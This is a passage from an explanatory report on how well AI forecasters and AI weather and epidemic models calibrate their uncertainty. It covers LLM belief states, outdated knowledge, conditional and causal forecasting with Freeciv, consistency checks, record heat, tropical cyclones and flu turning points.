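6. It can then recalibrate the average, using a correction fitted to other questions.

Here, "Bayesian" means that each forecast builds on the last. The model writes the new probability directly instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule.

In one run, the model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% when a search suggested that such renamings usually fail. It rose to 65% when the model found President Trump's executive order, and stayed there for seven steps. In its final answer, the model lowered the forecast to 28%, reasoning that the site used fixed map images that take years to update. The name did not appear. The other four runs did not consider how slowly the map images are updated, and the average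 forecast was 57%.

The model found the right consideration in this run, but its revisions look too large. The squared changes in its forecast add up to 0.70, whereas a calibrated forecaster that starts at 50% should average 0.25 by the time the outcome is known. One run can exceed that average by luck. The last drop is stronger evidence of a problem, because it followed from concerns the model had already come across but not yet taken into account.

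The ablation tests, which remove one part of the system at a time, used 400 past questions from ForecastBench. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, the belief state (a running forecast) added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but nothing for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of the gain came on market questions, where copying the market price scored 81.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2 on those questions with the belief state, but without it the model started from the market price and made the forecast worse, scoring 78.9.

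Averaging more runs also helped. Recalibration did not clearly help Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller test, deleting the search history and keeping only the latest belief state and search result did no detectable harm.

A version that used Bayes' rule performed worse than the model's own running forecast. On 80 questions, its best variant scored 65.7, against 70.4 for the running forecast. In this version, a model rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and the program calculated the new probability from the two ratings. It worked best when the program gave each result only about a third of its full weight. One likely reason is that news articles repeat one another, so giving each full weight counts the same evidence several times.

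*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that lets the model decide when to write a summary, then deletes the search results behind it. This alone improved an untrained model's Brier score on 126 Polymarket questions from 0.221 to 0.193. Forecasts generally became more accurate from the first summary to the last, so the revisions helped, but this doesn't show that they were the right size. The researchers then trained the model with a second AI system that graded its research and penalised unsupported jumps in probability, without using outcomes. The best trained version scored 0.147, still worse than the market's 0.134.

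### Knowledge that has gone out of date

A model also needs to identify which of its facts may have changed since its training cutoff. If it treats a former prime minister as still in office, it will misread the news from the start.

Stated and measured confidence give little warning that a model's knowledge is out of date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six small models who held certain posts or owned certain companies. Existing methods based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of correctness barely distinguished facts that had changed since the models' cutoff from facts that hadn't, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. That makes sense, because a model may have learned the old answer very well.

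A probe trained on the models' activations scored 0.80 to 0.93 at detecting outdated facts among ones it had not seen. The changes happened after the models were trained, so the probe can't have detected them directly, but it may have picked up signs that a fact was likely to change, such as how often a post changes hands. In a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of its answers, the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a simple estimate of how often each kind of fact changes.

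Models can also be wrong about where their knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to about chance on facts dated after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know the answers for facts dated up to early 2023, seven quarters later. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that some models give a cutoff date that is too early while also inventing events from long after their training ended.

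GPT-5, by contrast, underestimated what it knew. It picked the right value for 76% of the facts that could not be answered by repeating the previous month's figure, but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. It said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then guessed $55.51, which was exactly right. The multiple-choice format somewhat exaggerates this underconfidence, because people too can often recognise a figure among four options that they could not have recalled. But GPT-5 did identify where its knowledge ended. It stopped claiming to know the facts in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter in which its answers stopped being accurate.

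Telling GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date stopped most of its claims to already know the outcome but did not remove that knowledge. Those claims fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. This also casts some doubt on EvolveCast, which relied on such an instruction and used models with undisclosed training cutoffs. A model whose training data included the outcome would have had good reason not to change its forecast when given the news.

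## What happens when causes interact or history offers no guide?

People about to act on a forecast often want to know what their action would change, which can't be worked out from past frequencies alone. Past frequencies are also a poor guide when a trend reaches unprecedented levels. Language models have done worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones, and both models and people have badly misjudged trends without close precedents. Some of these faults can be detected before any outcome is known, because a model's probabilities contradict one another.

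### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the chance of an event B. A conditional forecast gives the chance of B in the cases where another event, A, happens. A causal forecast gives the chance of B if someone made A happen.

Alexander illustrates the difference with an American election. The opposition may win because the economy is already bad, and the bad economy may then continue. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the election result has no effect on the economy:

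| Economy before the election | Chance | Opposition wins | Recession the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The overall chance of a recession is 45%. Two thirds of the opposition's wins come in weak economies, where the chance of a recession is 70%, and the rest come in economies where it is 20%. The chance of a recession given an opposition win is therefore ⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 20%, or 53%. Given an opposition loss, it is about 33%. A voter who read these figures as cause and effect would conclude that an opposition win raises the risk of a recession by about 20 points, when it doesn't raise the risk at all.

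The causal answer uses the same recession rates but weights them by how common each kind of economy is overall, not by how common it is among opposition wins:

$$P(B \text{ if someone made } A \text{ happen}) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(B \mid A, z)$$

Here $z$ is the state of the economy before the vote, and the answer is 45% whoever wins. Statisticians call this calculation the back-door adjustment, and it works only if $z$ covers everything that influences both the election and the later economy, and leaves out anything the election changes. The 53% is still the right figure for an investor who only wants to know what to expect after an opposition win.

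According to Alexander, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that AI systems could approximate causal forecasts by making many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no background conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for a model. At least one company already does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. If the list of conditions omits an important common cause, forecasting every combination won't correct the resulting error.

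### How models handle conditional questions

When the institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. Alexander, who reports this without figures, says the systems didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The researchers expect gradual improvement but still rate AI below the top superforecasters on such questions. They are preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

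Recent models can probably do the arithmetic that causal questions require. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven of them tables of counts and asked what would happen if someone imposed a treatment. Their answers almost always agreed with the back-door adjustment, although the comparison used only five tables. For a real election there is no such table, so the model has to decide which background conditions matter and estimate every number itself.

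Some companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes forecasting both branches together, which removes the accidental differences that two separate runs would introduce. Both branches can still rest on the same wrong assumption.

Testing any of this on real events is slow. Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, and they usually can't score a causal forecast at all, because they can't observe what happens both with and without the cause.

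### Replaying a game of Freeciv

To get around this, the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival nations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A researcher can save a game, change one thing, and play on from the same point.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, computer players play a game to turn 60, and a program writes a report of roughly 300 lines, with maps, on the state of the world. A model reads the report and forecasts events between turns 90 and 270, such as whether the Komi nation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a causal question, the program copies the saved game, makes the change the question describes, plays on, and scores the forecast against what happens in the altered game.

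Two pilots have tried this, one by switching a nation's government to a republic and the other by giving a nation 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison made forecasts closer to the altered world's outcomes when told about the change. The average improvements were small, ranging from 0.013 to 0.062.

In a further check, adding an "if" clause that changed nothing left Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score almost the same, at 0.165 against 0.169. When the clause instead introduced the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The model was therefore responding to the change, not just the wording, but it forecast the consequences badly.

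The models also struggled to forecast without any intervention. Their average Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about how the game would develop ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although all nine answered questions about the report on the state of the game almost perfectly.

The current release plays each world forward once, so its outcomes are as noisy as real ones, and a difference between an original world and its altered copy may be partly luck. The institute proposes replaying each world many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. This is the most useful part of the plan, but it has not been built yet. With 400 replays, the observed frequency would typically be within 2.5 percentage points of the true probability. An individual forecast of 40% could then be judged right or wrong, which is never possible for a single real event.

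Skill at Freeciv may not carry over to politics, because the game has fixed rules and its computer players don't adapt as people do. Across 30 models, scores on the game had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real-world data questions. This suggests some shared skill, but the correlation is too weak for one test to replace the other.

### Probabilities that cannot all be right

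Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. A gambler could sell the model a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. So we can tell before the election that at least one of the model's forecasts is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test with ten rules. They asked models logically related questions separately and measured the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against their answers. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke five of the rules on questions from forecasting platforms. It counts only violations at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

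| Rule | Violations |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 56% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 24% |
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of "A and B" | 41% |

The third and fourth rules allow a range of answers, so they are easier to satisfy by luck.

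Violations of the last rule predicted accuracy well across the models, with correlations with Brier scores of 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Violations of the rule about opposites were much less reliable predictors, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the 0.92 probably overstates how well a consistency check would predict a new model's accuracy.

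Passing the checks is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who always says 50% satisfies several of the rules, including the first two. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its performance on the other rules.

Newer systems still produce contradictory forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with news search on ForecastBench questions. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points above or below 100%. For three or more options, exactly one of which had to happen, the total was typically off by about 47 points.

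In their remedy, a second model writes related questions, the forecaster answers each one separately, and a small trained model reads all the answers and the reasoning behind them before revising the probabilities. This cut consistency violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the score by just 2.8%, so most of the gain came from using the reasoning to work out which forecasts were wrong. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra attempts, since averaging ten runs on the original question improved the score by 6.6%.

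*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two similar consistency measures. One likely reason for the difference is that it is easier for a model to give consistent answers when it sees all of an event's possible outcomes together.

### A warning that needs no outcome

Potash's main test compares a model's direct estimate of a probability with the value implied by its other estimates. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance that a news source is careful, a 90% chance that the source's report is true if it is careful, and a 50% chance if it is not. Together these imply a 74% chance that the report is true. If the model's direct estimate is 60%, the two answers differ by 14 percentage points.

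The average gap between two answers to the same question was only 1.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and it was larger for weaker models. Within every model, forecasts with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. This is partly guaranteed, because two distant answers can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful to someone who must decide which forecasts to distrust before the outcomes are known.

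A gap between a model's direct answer and the answer built from parts doesn't show which one to keep. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was usually worse, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the answer built from parts was worse on average. A small gap offers only limited reassurance, because both answers may share a mistake. Potash's puzzles also supplied all the evidence in the prompt, whereas a question about a real war never does.

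### Trends that continue and trends that break

According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow.

Some experts told Alexander that they saw no problem with the forecasts. One surprise does not prove miscalibration, since events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But it should reduce trust in the forecasters. Suppose someone was 90% sure that 5% was a reasonable figure and thought there was a 10% chance that the right figure was 50%. After the solution, their confidence in the 5% figure should fall to 47%.

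Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but the score reached 94% by September (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054.

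Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older one. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the two rates, but the faster trend continued. For maths, Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas than there turned out to be, and there was little history for estimating that gap.

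Experience in other fields may have made this worse. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warned that the rule "things will change more slowly than you think" works well for short-term questions but can mislead on longer-term ones.

But a forecaster who learned from this to extrapolate rapid growth would make the opposite mistake elsewhere. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers. Each epidemic later peaked and declined. More capable models gave worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between ability and accuracy, because they recognised the exponential growth and projected it further. When growth was linear before a similar drop, more capable models gave better forecasts (+0.61).

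The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 noted the main risk to its forecast of Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, which was that a currency reform might end it. But it did not allow for that risk in its numbers, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues chose those three subjects because the trends had broken, so the results don't show how often such failures occur. But the pattern also appeared in measles records that they had not selected this way. Giving the models the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, perhaps because the better models had memorized what happened.

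AI progress and the epidemics both looked like rapid growth early on, but AI progress kept accelerating and the epidemics collapsed. A forecaster who can't tell from past data which will happen needs a range wide enough to include both outcomes.

### A hundred questions, one shock

Most of Todd's misses depend on the same fact, that AI progress stayed fast, so they are not independent failures. A forecaster who had given the slower trend an even chance could have missed all of them through bad luck on that one question. The 5% forecast is harder to excuse, because by mid-2026 the faster trend had been visible for more than a year.

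A standard formula shows how much links between outcomes reduce the value of a track record. If $n$ outcomes have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 questions are worth about nine. Suppose a forecaster gives all 100 events a 70% chance and 55% of them happen. If the events are independent, that is strong evidence of overconfidence, because chance typically moves the result by only 5 points. With a correlation of 0.1, chance typically moves it by 15 points, so the same result could easily be bad luck. A good record is weaker evidence for the same reason.

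The Freeciv benchmark has this problem too. Its 4,655 yes-or-no forecasting questions come from only 11 game worlds, and one war can change hundreds of answers. If outcomes within a world had an average correlation of 0.1, the whole set would provide about as much information as 110 independent questions. Adding worlds would therefore help much more than adding questions about the same worlds.

Merrill and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Four of their six types of game question showed the harmful effect of ability and two did not, as they had predicted from how the game works. They put the chance of this match at 1 in 64, but they concede in their appendix that the true figure is higher because all six types used the same worlds.

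Links between events also matter to anyone preparing for several at once. Suppose each of ten countries has a 10% chance of banning grain exports next year. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least five impose a ban is about 0.16%. If one failed harvest would cause all ten bans, the chance is 10%. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on each country and still misjudge the chance of five or more bans by a factor of about 60. Consistency checks would not catch the error, because both answers obey the rules of probability. A food agency worried about simultaneous bans would have to ask about them directly.

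### A million crowd forecasts

The largest calibration record is a study of about a million crowd forecasts, which found good calibration overall but bias in some important subjects. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published it in *PNAS* in 2026 (preprint title: *The knowability of the future*). In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, Tabarrok (2026) names the study's four platforms as Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus.

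Blizovsky (2026) reports in *Tel Aviv University Study* that the crowds overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. A government that relied on the overall record would therefore trust forecasts of war too much.

A million contracts provide far fewer than a million independent tests, because markets often list many contracts on the same election or war. A bias measured over thousands of conflict contracts may therefore come from a handful of conflicts. The overall result is more reliable because it combines many subjects and periods.

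Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is weak evidence of how much the crowds knew. The objection is fair, since Brier's constant forecast of rain was also perfectly calibrated. It matters for infectious disease, for example, where Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets did worse than simple statistical forecasts.

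The technology result also shows that correcting forecasts by broad subject can make some of them worse. Crowds overestimated the chances of technological events in general, but forecasters underestimated progress in AI. Lowering every technology forecast to remove the first bias would have made the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem even less accurate.

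## How well do AI weather and epidemic models state their own uncertainty?

The best AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on decades of atmospheric data and not language models, estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts well in ordinary weather and fairly well in record heat, but they are overconfident about tropical cyclone winds. Much less evidence exists for weather unlike anything in the training data, and in the most direct experiment the model failed with no sign of uncertainty in its forecasts. Epidemic forecasts are least trustworthy at turning points, when people most need them.

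Weather is the best-documented case of calibrated forecasting in a system with many interacting parts. Air, sea and land affect one another across the globe, but forecasters learn the outcomes within days at thousands of places, and the laws of physics don't change. The weather also doesn't react to forecasts, whereas people often react to forecasts of an epidemic.

### Fifty forecasts instead of one

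Small errors in measuring today's weather grow quickly, and a single forecast doesn't show how far they will grow. Weather centres therefore produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts called runs that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If London exceeds 35°C in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast chance of that is 30%.

The spread of an ensemble is the standard deviation of its runs. In a calibrated ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more run. It varies around the true average by the spread, $\sigma$, and the average of $N$ runs is itself off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so the typical error of the ensemble average should be

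$$\text{typical error} = \sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{N}}$$

With 50 runs, an ensemble's error should be only 1% larger than its spread. Forecasters correct the spread for the number of runs, then divide it by the actual error to get the spread-skill ratio. A ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is overconfident. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) reports a ratio below 1 for five-run ensembles from StormCast, an AI model of local storms.

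A spread-to-error ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a model can tell its good forecasts from its bad ones, because a model with the same spread every day could also have that ratio. A better test is to group the forecasts by spread and check the ratio in each group. Another is to sort the runs by value and see where the outcome falls among them. If 50 runs are well calibrated, the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions, so it should be above every run about 2% of the time and below every run equally often. If it lands at both ends more often than that, the spread is too small.

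### The continuous ranked probability score

The standard score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, define it as

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast chance that the value will be at or below $z$, $y$ is the actual value, and the second term is 1 if $y$ was at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. The squared bracket is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will it be at or below $z$?", and the integral adds up these scores over every $z$. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better.

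For an ensemble with runs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, a version that corrects for the number of runs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}|x_j - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\sum_{j \ne l}|x_j - x_l|$$

The fair continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average absolute error of a forecast's runs minus half the average gap between two runs, and lower is better. Suppose three runs give 20, 22 and 24°C and the temperature reaches 25°C. The average error is 3 degrees and the average gap is 2.67, so the score is 1.67. Runs of 21.5, 22 and 22.5°C also have an average error of 3 degrees, but they score 2.67 because their spread is too narrow.

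### Where the spread comes from

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based ensemble that most AI models are compared with. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (Bonte and Vannitsem, 2026), ECMWF varies the starting conditions by adding disturbances chosen because they grow fast, as well as differences between parallel estimates of the current weather. ECMWF tunes the size of the disturbances to make the ensemble's spread match its errors, so even a physics-based ensemble's calibration depends partly on past results.

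AI weather models learn the spread of their forecasts from data. Google DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It refines random noise step by step into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later, and different noise gives a different run. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, feeds random noise into the network as it forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the network is trained, using groups of four runs, to turn this noise into realistic uncertainty.

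*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) explains that the training score is an "almost fair" version of the CRPS. Under the fully corrected formula, if every run but one matches the outcome exactly, the last run can be any distance away without worsening the score, because its error and its gaps from the other runs cancel out.

DeepMind's newer WeatherNext 2 combines four separately trained networks, which are meant to represent uncertainty due to limited knowledge. It also randomly perturbs each network's parameters at every step, which is meant to represent randomness in the weather itself.

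In its original tests, *GenCast* (2023) had a spread-skill ratio close to 1 from the second or third forecast day onwards, meaning that the spread of its ensemble roughly matched its forecast error. ECMWF began running AIFS ENS operationally on 1 July 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, including for surface temperature (ECMWF, 2025). The second version, in use since 12 May 2026, produces 51 runs four times a day, each covering 15 days.

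Bonte and Vannitsem compared the first version with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 100 forecasts from July to November 2025. The two represented the size and pattern of errors in a standard measure of air pressure aloft about equally well. Neither covered every kind of error. For example, if the runs differ only in how far north a storm goes, the ensemble does not cover an error to the east. The error patterns an ensemble covered depended heavily on the number of runs, so 50 runs represent only part of the uncertainty.

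### Record heat

In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models. But the AI models they tested gave only one forecast each and were trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 42°C are equally likely, such a model forecasts 39°C and misses the 50% chance of breaking a 40°C record. *Beyond the record* makes this objection. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that even single-forecast AI models carried more information about extremes than physics-based models in most settings.

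Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested full ensembles on land temperatures in 2022. They counted a record whenever the temperature passed the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The first three columns cover forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

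| Ensemble | CRPS improvement on physics | Brier improvement for records | Records observed for every 100 forecast | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | – | 148 | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 14% | 72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast (operational version) | 17% | 21% | about 95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | about 97 | 9–17% |

The physics-based ensemble was overconfident, with a spread-skill ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 in the first days, rising to 0.88 by day five. The AI ensembles were well calibrated overall, and also when Wessel and colleagues grouped the forecasts by spread, apart from a slight shortfall in GenCast's widest ones. This is good evidence of self-knowledge, because the models gave wider ranges to the forecasts that really were less certain.

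The statistical correction fixed the physics-based ensemble's overall spread but made it forecast too many records, so a correction fitted to ordinary days can fail on extreme ones. The extra record forecasts also make the corrected ensemble look better than it is in the last column, which counts only cases where a record occurred and so ignores false alarms. Because the column includes only those cases, the 2% rule doesn't apply to it, and even a perfect ensemble would have more than 2% of records above all its runs.

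The results also depend on which reconstruction of past weather is used to check the forecasts. Researchers need these reconstructions because thermometers don't cover the whole map. Two standard reconstructions contained about 623,000 and 796,000 record-breaking events for 2022, but only 317,000 were in both. When researchers switched to the other reconstruction, the AI models lost much of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the physics-based ensemble on record-breaking events.

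Wessel and colleagues then checked 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's. But about half of the station records were hotter than every run of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. This is likely because each forecast covers a square up to about 28 km wide, while a thermometer measures one spot. Someone who needs a forecast for a particular town should allow for more uncertainty than the ensemble shows.

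Van Velthoven and colleagues studied forecasts of heat that would break the old records by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation in the local monthly maximum. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 55% to 62% better than the physics-based one on a version of the CRPS that covers only such extremes. Most of this advantage came from cases where the extreme heat did not occur, because the physics-based ensemble had forecast it about eight times as often as it happened. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, and in those WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

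The two studies even disagree about whether the physics-based ensemble forecasts too few extremes or too many. They used different reconstructions as the truth, and Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may penalise the physics-based ensemble. Both studies tested the 2022 version of the ensemble, which ECMWF has since upgraded several times.

### Tropical cyclones

AI ensembles forecast a cyclone's path very well but its strength less well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms scored in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual path a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. But its peak winds were too weak and its spread was too small. The winds in ECMWF's analysis fell outside the whole ensemble too often, usually because they were stronger than any of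 its forecasts. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread.

Part of the problem is that the global data used for training blur a cyclone's strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a DeepMind model also trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Five days ahead, its average position error was 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its spread-skill ratio for position was close to 1 at most lead times. For wind strength, its spread was slightly too small but matched its errors much more closely than in GenCast or the physics-based ensemble. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have begun using the model.

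The model tested by Alet and colleagues needs so little compute that it can be run 1,000 times instead of 50, which matters for rare events. An event with a 1% chance will be missing from all 50 runs about 61% of the time, and the smallest nonzero chance 50 runs can give is 2%. If protecting a port costs a thousandth of the damage it would prevent, the port should act on any chance above 0.1%. For users with that ratio of cost to damage, Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 runs were more valuable seven days ahead than 50 runs were five days ahead.

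### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A record in one place may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so tests on local records don't show how a model performs on weather unlike anything in its training data. To test that, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above from data for 1979 to 2015. They trained an AI model called FourCastNet on the rest, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms.

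The model consistently forecast storms that were much too weak, as it did for Hurricane Lee in 2023. Lower pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm, and the researchers counted anything below 970 hectopascals as Category 5. They made 255 forecasts of Lee, using five separately trained copies of the model and 51 starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts went below 970 when the model had the full training data, but every one stayed above 980 when the strong storms were left out of that data. When a storm was stronger than any in the training data at the start of a forecast, the model predicted that it would weaken.

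The ensemble showed no sign of a problem because all five copies had been trained without the same kind of storm, so they agreed with one another and were all wrong. This illustrates Young's point that separately trained networks can agree even on cases none of them has learned. The model's routine forecasts gave no warning either, since it predicted everyday weather and weaker cyclones as well as the fully trained version did. A control version trained with the same amount of data removed at random forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, so the failure was not simply due to a shortage of data.

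Sun and colleagues' result is strong evidence that FourCastNet could not extrapolate to stronger storms, but weaker evidence about the ensembles now in use. FourCastNet gives a single forecast, so they created the spread by retraining the model and varying the starting conditions by only a tenth of the usual amount. Nobody had trained that spread to match the forecast errors. A model trained on the CRPS might do better, but that training rewards the right spread only for weather in the training data.

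The model did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data. It then forecast that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms it did about as well as the fully trained version. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, despite having equally low pressures, because they form and grow differently. Good forecasts seem to depend on whether the training data contain a similar process somewhere, rather than similar pressure values.

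More accurate input data can make an AI weather model's forecasts worse if they differ from the data it was trained on. When ECMWF upgraded its forecasting system in May 2026, its estimates of the current weather became more accurate. ECMWF (2026) reports that starting its AI model from these estimates made the model's forecasts significantly worse until ECMWF retrained it on them.

### Epidemics and turning points

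Unlike a hurricane, an epidemic can change course because people have read the forecast. If a forecast of full hospitals persuades people to stay at home, the hospitals may not fill up. Governments also close and reopen schools, and new variants appear, so past outbreaks are a less reliable guide than past weather.

The main American record of epidemic forecasts comes from forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many teams in a common format. *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) says the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in March 2020, building on earlier flu competitions run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each team gave a median and 11 ranges for each quantity, and the hub combined these into one "ensemble" forecast, meaning a combination of different teams' models rather than many runs of one model. The ensemble's short-term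 forecasts were precise, but they became less accurate towards four weeks ahead.

Researchers usually score epidemic forecasts with the weighted interval score, which averages Winkler's interval score over several prediction intervals. With many intervals, it comes close to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) used for weather forecasts, so both kinds of forecast are scored in much the same way.

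*Flusion* (2024) shows how a good average score can hide a failure at a turning point. Flusion, a system trained on several sources of flu data, had the best overall score in the 2023/24 season of FluSight, the American flu forecasting hub. That winter, hospital admissions peaked twice in many northern states. Before the second rise, both Flusion and the hub's combined forecast typically predicted that admissions would keep falling.

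A model can still be well calibrated when its central forecast misses a second rise, as long as its range allows for one. Coverage over a whole season is a poor check on this because it can hide failures around turning points, when hospitals most need reliable ranges. Suppose a model's 95% ranges contain the true value in every forecast made during 27 ordinary weeks, but in only half of those made during the three weeks around a turning point. Its coverage for the season is still exactly 95%.

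Ranges for epidemics can also be too wide. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports on 20 weekly rounds of forecasts in 2025, each up to 28 days ahead. The 95% ranges contained 99.5% of the figures for COVID-19 cases, 97.7% for COVID-19 hospitalisations and 99.6% for influenza hospitalisations. Ranges that are too wide are safer than ranges that are too narrow, but a hospital that prepared for the top of each range would often have kept more beds free than it needed. The results come from a single season, so they don't show how often the ranges would contain the actual figures in a more unusual one.

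In tests by Merrill and colleagues, the more capable language models were worse at allowing for an epidemic's peak, so language models are not an obvious solution.

### Widening the ranges after misses

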